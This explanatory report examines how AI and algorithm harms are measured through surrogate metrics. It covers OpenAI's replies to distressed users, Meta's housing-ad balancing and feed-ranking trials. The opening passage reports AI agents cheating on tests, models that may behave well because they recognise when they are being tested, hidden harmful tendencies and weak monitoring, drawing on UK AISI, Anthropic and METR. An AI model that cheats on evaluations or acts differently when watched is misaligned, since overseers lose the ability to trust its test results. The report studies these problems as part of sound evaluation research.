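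UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of a model's training, including its safety training, strongly influence how often it cheats. If models behaved well mainly because they recognised tests, and more capable models recognised them better, we might expect cheating to fall as capability rises. The absence of a clear fall is weak evidence against recognition as the main explanation, since greater capability could also help a model find ways to cheat.

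Anthropic argues that the break-ins are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. The models in those incidents also lacked the released versions' safeguards. In simulations of the incidents, newer models acted harmfully much less often, although Anthropic still found their rates concerning.

Test results are one of four grounds that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden tendency to pursue harmful aims across many situations. The others are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize when they are being tested. It also discusses the possibility that a model might misbehave only in particular circumstances that are hard to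 find.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of their review but removed nothing from it. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to safeguards and safety training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out dangerous tendencies. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume, which makes the low misconduct rates it found less reassuring.

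If the risk is low because models have limited capability, a falling misconduct rate may not keep it low in later models. UK AISI points out that a more capable agent could do more damage each time it cheats, even if it cheats no more often. An agent that misbehaves half as often but causes three times as much damage each time does 50% more harm in total.

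## Flagged replies to chatbot users in distress

A chatbot can harm someone through its replies alone. People tell chatbots that they feel suicidal, or describe delusions, and a bad reply could make things worse. The company that runs the chatbot can inspect the reply but usually can't see what the person does next, so it measures replies.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published detailed figures of this kind in October 2025. They showed that bad replies had become much rarer, but they didn't cover what happened to the users. Other researchers have run randomised trials that did measure what happened to participants, though probably few of them were in crisis.

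### How a company measures its replies

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes guides that set out signs of distress and good and bad ways to respond. For example, if a user prefers talking to ChatGPT over real people, the reply should encourage contact with others. If a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the reply should take the fear seriously without agreeing with the belief.

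An automatic system picks out conversations that show signs of distress, and OpenAI estimates how many of the replies fall short of the guides. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors have also graded samples of replies, written ideal ones or advised OpenAI. OpenAI's staff can read only a small share of the conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

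Signs of crisis are so rare that even a low rate of false flags can distort the count of flagged messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier finds 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in every thousand other messages (both rates are invented). It would then flag about 1,000 messages by mistake, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. If an update halved the rate of false flags, the total number of flags would fall by 46% without any change in users' mental health. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

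### The figures for October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, the default model in ChatGPT, after training it to follow the guides more closely. The table shows the results for the three kinds of distress OpenAI examined. "Bad replies" are those that did not fully comply with the guides, or that clinicians judged undesirable.

| Signs of distress | Users showing them in a given week | Fall in bad replies, ordinary traffic | Fall in bad replies, hard cases graded by clinicians | Compliant replies in automatic test of hard cases |
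|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

Among a million weekly users, these small percentages would amount to 700 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 with signs of suicidal planning. Some people show more than one kind of sign.

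OpenAI compared the October update of GPT-5 with the August version in ordinary traffic and in the automatic test, but the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. Their results also include any change between GPT-4o and the August version, so they don't show how much difference the October update made.

OpenAI reported the relative fall in bad replies for ordinary traffic, but not their rate. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1,500 users with signs of suicidal planning received one important reply, the first drop would mean 195 fewer users receiving a bad one, and the second about 10 fewer.

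The clinicians' grades are the closest thing here to a held-out measure, because OpenAI used its guides both to train the model and to score it. The grades are not fully independent, since clinicians from the same network also helped write ideal replies. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random, so the grades depended considerably on who was grading. Random disagreement probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was, because some good replies from both models get bad marks. The agreement rate can't show whether the clinicians' shared idea of a good reply helps users.

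### Hard test cases and ordinary traffic

In automatic tests, the August model failed 73% of the cases involving psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built its new tests around situations its existing models handled badly. The error rates therefore don't represent ordinary traffic, where most conversations are easier.

Choosing cases this way also favours the new model, because the tests concentrate on the old model's known weaknesses and may miss the new model's. Failures fell by 90% and 95% in the two new tests, which cover psychosis or mania and emotional attachment, but by less than half in two older tests on self-harm.

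The measure also doesn't cover everything that makes a reply good. For the new tests, the addendum describes the score as the share of replies without content that OpenAI's policies disallow, as judged by another language model. A harmless but cold reply might pass. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a chatbot, OLMo, that pulled back as people revealed more suicide risk. The study tested one model with therapists as participants and measured how well the replies fitted clinical guidelines, not how they affected people in crisis.

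### Figures from 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) covers cases where the danger becomes clear only gradually. ChatGPT can now use short notes about warning signs in a user's earlier conversations. In tests that imitated long, high-risk conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests spread over several conversations, using the newer GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively.

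These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, which would eliminate three quarters of the failures, or from 20% to 30%, which would eliminate an eighth. OpenAI also checked for a side effect and found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

Outside testers have been less positive. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas, according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). Another article from October, Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026), covers a report that a different safeguard, alerts to parents, had failed. A company can improve its chatbot's replies without fixing such alerts,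 and a count of bad replies would not show that the alerts had failed.

### How a better reply could fail to help

OpenAI's reports from October 2025 and May 2026 give no figures on whether users sought help, recovered or came to harm. A better reply could plausibly save lives, for example by persuading someone to call a friend. It could also fail to prevent harm in several ways, and there is much more evidence for some of these than for others.

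| What could go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The user ignores a helpline notice | Good evidence from helplines, but not from chatbots |
| The notice contains the wrong number | Researchers found this in ChatGPT |
| The change to the chatbot upsets the user | Observational evidence from online forums |
| The user moves to a less careful service | Indirect evidence |
| The user hides their distress from the chatbot | Argument only |

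Many people at risk don't act on a suggestion to seek help. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline offers an online questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, which about 3,800 people fill in each month. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, report that 70% of them have severe suicidal thoughts but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Some of the rest may call later, but researchers can't check because the service is anonymous.

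People may also doubt that a helpline would help. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, this was the most common reason among 74 people at risk of suicide for not planning to use one. Even after talking to a trained person, people often don't seek further help. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study in which only 42% of 654 American callers followed through after crisis line staff referred them to health care.

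Sometimes the referral is faulty. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* reports that ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988, the current American crisis line. A grader who checked only whether a reply mentioned a helpline would have passed those replies.

A good reply may achieve little, as one death illustrates. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. According to her mother's account in a Speaking of Suicide article (2025), ChatGPT advised her to get professional help and confide in people she loved, but it also helped her write a suicide note. A single case can't show how often good advice works.

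The same article argues that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it began to notify the police or other people. This is plausible but untested. If fewer people did confide in it, the number of flagged conversations would fall, but users would be as distressed as before and would have lost one place to talk about it.

### Users who leave

Users may also move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. A company that counts only its own bad replies would not notice the harm. Suppose 10% of replies to distressed users are bad, and a change cuts this to 3.5%, the same relative fall that OpenAI reported for suicide. If a share $d$ of these users move to a service where 30% of replies are bad, the overall rate is

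$$3.5\%\,(1-d) + 30\%\,d.$$

If about a quarter of these users leave, the overall rate returns to 10%. The company would still report a 65% fall, much as in the invented example where flags halved but harm did not. If only 5% left, the overall rate would be 4.8%, and most of the benefit would remain.

Nobody has published a count of distressed users who left ChatGPT after the October update, but some evidence suggests that people might leave. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

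People also try to replace chatbots they have lost. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) cites a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Many compared the loss to a death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Unlike Soulmate's users, who had to leave, people whose chatbot becomes more cautious can choose to keep using it.

Do and colleagues also looked for distress caused by the changes themselves. They collected 30 cases in which a company altered or withdrew a chatbot that people used for companionship. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of these. One was ChatGPT's switching to a different model when a conversation becomes emotional. Some users complained that this interrupted conversations with the model they preferred. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

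For 19 of the occasions, Do and colleagues analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used classifiers to detect signs of distress and compared the trends with those in unrelated forums. When a change took effect, the odds that a post expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, and the odds that it expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%. The increase in suicidal expression was larger when a change removed something users relied on for their relationship with the chatbot.

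These results don't show that safety changes cause suicides. The researchers averaged together changes made for safety, commercial and technical reasons. They included only changes that had already provoked a documented negative reaction, except when users lost access altogether, and this probably makes the average look worse. The classifiers are also proxy measures. Upset users may post more than contented ones, and someone who mourns a chatbot may use words that a classifier associates with suicide.

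### Trials that measured people

Randomised trials give better evidence on how a chatbot's behaviour affects its users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

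None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this association does not show that limiting use would make anyone less lonely.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how companionable a chatbot was. They added a fixed pattern of numbers, multiplied by a "dose" between −1 and 1, to the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. At −1 the model was cold and formal. At 1 it was very warm, joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four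 weeks. The table compares all the warm versions with all the cold ones.

| Measure | Difference with warm versions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Mood just after a conversation (0–100) | +2.5 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
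| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |

The emotional health measure combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health measure combined loneliness and social connection. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects on either. But people who talked to the warm versions felt more attached, and their sadness when the conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. A developer who used attachment as a surrogate for mental health would have predicted harm that did not appear within four weeks.

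People who discussed emotional topics with the chatbot ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, the emotional group was about the same and the political group was better off. Talking about feelings may therefore have failed to provide a benefit more than it caused harm, although Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

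The effect of warmth also depended on the amount. Attachment peaked at a warmth of about 0.5 and was lower at 1, where many people found the chatbot excessive. A developer who toned down an extremely warm chatbot might therefore make its users more attached. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3, below the peak, so making most products less warm would probably reduce attachment as intended.

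### Trials of flattery

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested affirming chatbots in a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. They assigned people to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, chosen because uncritical support could do some harm.

People who used the affirming version were less satisfied with their real social contacts than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others, feel less understood by them or report worse wellbeing. The researchers had planned to examine social satisfaction, but not as a main outcome, so this finding needs to be replicated. People probably compared their friends and family with the affirming chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood.

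In an earlier experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a conflict in a live chat. Those with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right, by about one point on the rating scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. They also rated the replies as better and were more likely to say they would use the chatbot again. User ratings would therefore have been a misleading surrogate for the quality of the advice. However, the experiment recorded only intentions, and people may have made up anyway.

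Other trials have found little effect on wellbeing or relationships. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or, for comparison, to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that after 21 days of daily use, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and that four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With 183 people, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

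*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gave 992 people relationship advice from chatbots over five days. Only some of the chatbots used personal information about the user. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot changed mainly with repeated use, not with personalisation. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study can't show how they would have felt without one.

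### Whether the trials apply to people in crisis

These trials suggest that changing a chatbot's manner has small average effects on wellbeing over a few weeks, but they provide little evidence about the users in OpenAI's figures. If 0.15% of people show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a sample of 2,028 would include about three of them. A change in the chatbot's manner could greatly help or harm such people without noticeably changing the average.

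People who use companion apps may be closer to the group at risk. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users had less contact with other people. The researchers adjusted for the 63% who did not take the second survey, but they did not control who used the app or how much, so someone having a bad year might have seen fewer friends and talked to a chatbot more.

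## Demographic imbalance in Meta's housing ads

The US government accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of showing housing ads to some groups more than others. Unlike OpenAI, which chose its own measure of bad replies, Meta had to negotiate a measure with the government. It met the agreed targets. Researchers from Princeton University and the University of Southern California then tested the system from outside by buying ads. They found that it balanced audiences by race, but that ads reached fewer people for the same money.

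The outcome is whether people get a fair chance of finding a home. Neither Meta's compliance reports nor the researchers' tests cover who rented or bought one, but the researchers did count how many different people saw each ad. That count is closer to the outcome than Meta's measure, because people can't respond to an ad they never see.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience and a budget, and Meta's software picks which members of that audience see the ad. The software favours people it predicts will respond, for example by clicking. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which this selection skewed an ad's audience by race or gender even though the advertiser's targeting was neutral.

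The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, in its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It alleged that Meta had let advertisers choose audiences by race, sex and other protected traits. It also alleged that Meta itself used those traits in a "lookalike" tool, which finds users similar to a group the advertiser selects, and in deciding who saw each ad.

The two sides settled at once. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads. It also agreed to develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make each ad's audience more closely match the people eligible to see it.

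Meta modified the lookalike tool under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, but Imana and colleagues cite an outside audit that still found demographic bias. The 2022 settlement required numerical targets for who actually saw the ads.

### How Meta measures imbalance

Meta calls its measure "variance", although it is not the variance of statistics textbooks. It is based on impressions, where one impression is one showing of an ad to one user. If $e_g$ is the share of impressions that group $g$ would get in a balanced audience, and $d_g$ is the share it actually gets, then

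$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|.$$

Suppose men and women should each get 0.5 of the impressions, but men get 0.4 and women get 0.6. The variance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1+0.1)=0.1$, or 10%, so moving a tenth of all impressions from women to men would balance the audience.

The balanced shares come from the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw. If an eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women saw twice as many ads, the measure treats an ad as perfectly balanced when two thirds of its impressions go to women and one third to men.

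Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It doesn't ask for their race, so it estimates race from their surnames and zip codes using census statistics. It sorts people into four groups (African American, Hispanic, white and other) and calculates variance for race separately from variance for sex.

Calculating variance separately for race and sex can hide an imbalance. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of an eligible audience, and an ad's impressions are split equally between Black men and white women. Each race and each sex receives half of the impressions, so both variances are zero even though no Black woman saw the ad. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the civil rights group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) criticises VRS for missing such combinations and ignoring other protected traits, such as disability.

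### How the system changes an ad's audience

Whenever a user is about to see an ad, the ads that could fill the space compete in an automatic auction. Imana and colleagues give the formula for an ad's score:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}.$$

The estimated action rate is the chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants. Advertisers generally set only a budget, and Meta bids on their behalf. VRS multiplies the bid to make an ad more or less likely to win. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain how Meta's engineers built it:

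1. Meta counts the ad's impressions by sex and estimated race, and adds random noise to the counts to protect users' privacy.
2. When an eligible user appears, a model receives a list of numbers summarising that user, and information on which groups have had too few impressions. It does not receive the user's own sex or race.
3. The model decides whether to adjust the bid.
4. The auction runs as usual, and Meta periodically updates the counts.

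Meta trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for impressions that went to underserved groups and penalising it for those that went to overserved groups. The model never receives a user's sex or race directly, so it can succeed only if the summary of the user contains clues to both.

### The targets and the paid reviewer

In January 2023, the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for coverage, the share of housing ads with variance of at most 5% or 10%. The targets rose in stages. The table shows them for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, along with results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023 and 2024).

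| Measure | Target, January–April 2023 | Result | Target, May–August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second set of targets covers all ads with at least 300 impressions. These are slightly lower (80.1% for race at the 10% threshold, for example), and Meta met them too. Ads with fewer than 300 impressions have no target.

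Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays its fees, and the Justice Department approved the choice. For each reporting period, Guidehouse used totals supplied by Meta to recalculate every ad's variance, and its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. It also created test data on imaginary users and ads, had Meta process the data, and compared Meta's results with its own.

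These checks can catch mistakes in Meta's calculations. But Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test ads, so it had little way to check whether Meta's totals were right. It also received no information on costs. The settlement asked Guidehouse only to verify the agreed metrics, so it didn't have to check what an ad cost or how many people saw it.

In Guidehouse's 2023 test on synthetic data, the privacy noise raised the average variance for race from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads with a variance of 5% or less from 54.2% to 32.9%. The noise therefore tends to make Meta's results look worse than they are, and is unlikely to explain why Meta met its targets. However, it can determine whether a particular ad passes. The variance of one hypothetical ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs, although the underlying impressions never changed.

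### Ways to meet the targets without widening access

Imana and colleagues identify three ways in which Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

An advertising system can lower the variance without reaching a more balanced audience by showing an ad repeatedly to the same people. If 100 men see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, each sex has 100 impressions. If the balanced shares are equal, the variance is zero, even though a hundred times as many men as women saw the ad. The researchers recommend measuring reach, which is the number of different people who see an ad. Measuring reach by race would probably require Meta to redesign its counting, because the process that Timmaraju and colleagues describe clears each batch of surnames and zip codes after adding it to the totals.

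Meta could also meet its targets without correcting the largest ads. The target of 81% for race lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% threshold, and an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. To gauge the possible effect, Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. The largest 19% carried 78.9% of the 1.3 billion impressions. At the stricter 5% threshold, the 39% of ads allowed to exceed it could carry 90.3% of impressions.

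These figures show what the targets permit, and there is no evidence that Meta exploits the loophole. Guidehouse's results give a weak reason to doubt that it does. In 2024, ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the 10% threshold for race slightly more often (85.5%) than the wider group that included smaller ads (83.8%). But an ad can have far more than 1,000 impressions, so Meta could still be missing the threshold on the largest ads. Housing ads may also vary less in size than political ads. The researchers recommend separate targets for ads of different sizes, which would show whether Meta meets the threshold on the largest ones.

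Finally, Meta could balance an audience by levelling down, which means showing the ad to fewer people in the overserved group without showing it to anyone new. The targets don't require the total audience to stay the same size.

### The paired experiments

Imana and colleagues tested what VRS does in practice by running the same ad with and without it. They could not use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare those, and the declaration switches VRS on. Instead, they took six ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and declared one copy of each as housing.

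The researchers tested each ad three times for race and three times for gender, making 36 pairs. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 impressions. The target audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers took Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, and inferred each viewer's race from their location.

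VRS reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 race tests, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender was already under 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 gender tests, and VRS reduced it further in some of them.

The researchers couldn't see the balanced shares Meta was aiming for, so they estimated them from the average audience of their own VRS ads. This is partly circular, since ads tend to be close to their own average. However, the estimates (42% Black and 58% white, 45% male and 55% female) were within a percentage point of the make-up of the accounts Meta had matched to the voter lists. The improvement in racial balance is therefore probably real. These results are better evidence than the compliance reports because they don't rely on Meta's totals.

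VRS also reduced the average number of people reached by 9.82% and raised the average cost per person reached by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, because both ads in a pair had the same budget. If $20 reaches 9.82% fewer people, each person costs about 11% more. This is likely because VRS bids more for users who are harder to win and passes up some who would have been cheap to reach.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the size of this effect:

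- VRS took a few hours to start working, so its effect in a one-day, $20 campaign may differ from its effect in a long or expensive one.
- None of the ads offered housing, and people may respond differently to those that do.
- The two copies of an ad went to separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other. They may have faced different competition from other advertisers.
- Declaring an ad as housing may trigger other rules as well as VRS, and the tests can't separate their effects.

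### When balance leaves both groups worse off

A smaller audience does not always mean that the underserved group loses. Suppose the number of people reached falls to a fraction $r$ of what it was, and a group's share of them rises from $s_0$ to $s_1$. The group gains only if

$$r\,s_1 > s_0.$$

With the average fall of 9.82%, $r$ is about 0.9, so the group's share must rise by more than about 11% of its old value. The table applies this to two invented ads that each reach 1,000 people before VRS balances them perfectly. The balanced shares are the researchers' estimates.

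| Ad | Variance before | Underserved group | Overserved group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly unbalanced by gender | 3% | Men: 420 before, 406 after | Women: 580 before, 496 after |
| Badly unbalanced by race | 12% | Black users: 300 before, 379 after | White users: 700 before, 523 after |

Balancing the second ad means that 79 more Black users and 177 fewer white users see it. Some people would think this trade worthwhile, particularly if Black users have long missed out on such ads. Balancing the first ad improves the measure, but fewer men and fewer women see the ad, much as in the surrogate paradox.

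The experiments fit this pattern. Imana and colleagues broke down the results by group for the hair product ad, which they ran in three gender tests and three race tests. Both groups lost viewers in all three gender tests and in one of the race tests. In another race test, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. (The researchers corrected some of the figures for men after publication, and report that this did not change their conclusions.)

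The race test in which fewer users in both groups saw the ad is surprising, because VRS had raised white users' share of impressions from between 35% and 40% to about 56%. For fewer white users to see the ad, either total impressions must have fallen sharply or the same white users must have seen it more often. The second explanation would be a mild version of the example in which one woman sees an ad 100 times.

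This ad normally went mostly to Black users, so VRS was moving impressions away from them. We therefore can't use the breakdown to estimate how many Black users would gain if VRS rebalanced a housing ad that had been reaching too few of them.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad under VRS. In 36 comparisons, the split campaigns usually reached more people in every group and cost less per person, so VRS's extra cost seems to come partly from its design.

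The researchers don't present this as a finished solution. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. They also compared the split campaigns with VRS ads, not ordinary ones, so they did not show whether balance costs more than ordinary advertising.

A housing advertiser could not easily use the method, since the settlement bars Meta from offering targeting options that describe protected traits. Meta could split the budget itself, using its own estimates of race. But the lawsuit challenged Meta's classification of users by protected traits, and some people might object to these estimates for the same reason, even though Meta would be using them to include people.

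### Meta's case for the system

Timmaraju and colleagues argue that the eligible audience is a reasonable baseline. Meta already restricts how advertisers can target housing ads, and its ranking software doesn't affect who is eligible. A large gap between the eligible audience and the audience that sees the ads may therefore be caused by the software. Because advertisers still choose the eligible audience, the ads should also stay reasonably relevant to the people who see them.

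This is a good argument for using variance to detect bias that the software adds, which was part of the government's complaint, but a weaker one for using it to measure access to housing. An ad aimed at an almost entirely white town would have no variance if the people who saw it matched the town's demographic mix. Variance also doesn't measure how many people an ad reaches.

Meta's public statements focus on the agreed metrics. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that the reviewer had verified Meta's compliance, but does not discuss reach or cost. Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, wrote that approaches to fairness were still evolving but that the company could not wait for consensus. Meta also chose to extend VRS to employment and credit ads in the United States, which the settlement did not require, and announced a further extension to housing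 and employment ads in Canada.

### After court oversight

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved it. Meta's duty to use VRS, the government's promise not to sue over the same issues and the court's power to enforce the agreement were all due to end then. Unless the two sides extended the agreement, Meta has since been free to weaken VRS or switch it off, and the government has been free to sue over anything Meta did after the settlement took effect.

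Neither side appears to have announced what happened next. When the settlement expired, the latest update on Austin's page was from December 2023. The government had also stopped posting updates well before the settlement expired. In December 2025, the Justice Department's web page on the case listed only five Guidehouse reports, the latest from October 2024, although about three more were due by then under the four-monthly schedule. Federal prosecutors in New York had last updated their separate page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, in January 2025. Guidehouse may have continued its reviews, since the settlement required it to send them to Meta and the department but not to publish them.

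Two days before the deadline, Meta's developer instructions still included special targeting limits for housing, employment and financial ads. Those limits restrict which audiences advertisers can choose, so they don't show whether Meta still uses VRS to decide who sees the ads.

Meta also uses VRS on employment and credit ads, where it has no legally binding target. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product ad again, declaring it first as an employment ad and then as a credit ad. Black users received 55% to 60% of the impressions, compared with 60% to 65% without VRS and 43% to 44% when the ad was declared as housing. Variance stayed above 10%. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta ran VRS much less strictly where no court could enforce a target. Anyone who can buy ads could repeat the paired tests to check whether Meta has relaxed VRS for housing too.

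## Hostile and one-sided posts in social media feeds

Meta ranks ordinary posts as well as ads. Like other social media companies, it uses software to predict which posts each user will react to and puts those near the top of the feed. Critics think this makes people more hostile towards their political opponents. Researchers can test this by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and then asking how they feel about the other party, so feed ranking has better outcome data than most uses of AI. In these experiments, showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources made no measurable difference to their attitudes, but showing them fewer hostile posts made them slightly warmer towards the other party.

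### How ranking might increase hostility

Ranking software mostly favours posts that people are likely to click on, like, share or comment on. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which sensational, moralising and hostile posts attracted more of these reactions. People also react to posts they agree with, so the software may show them more and more posts from their own side.

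The theory therefore has two possible intermediates, one-sided sources (the "echo chamber") and hostile posts. The usual outcome is affective polarisation, or dislike of people in the opposing party. Researchers measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that people are wrong to think that social media is a primary cause of polarisation or that the average user sees a lot of harmful content.

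### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo chamber theory on 23,377 American adults from 24 September to 23 December 2020, which included the presidential election. A Facebook classifier estimated the political leaning of each user and of their friends, pages and groups. For a random half of the users, the researchers moved everything from like-minded sources down the feed. Meta staff worked on the study, but the academics made the final decisions about the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

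The table shows what share of the posts people saw came from each kind of source, and what share Facebook's systems classified as uncivil.

| Posts seen | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources with the opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From other sources | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

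After the election, the researchers surveyed both groups on eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party
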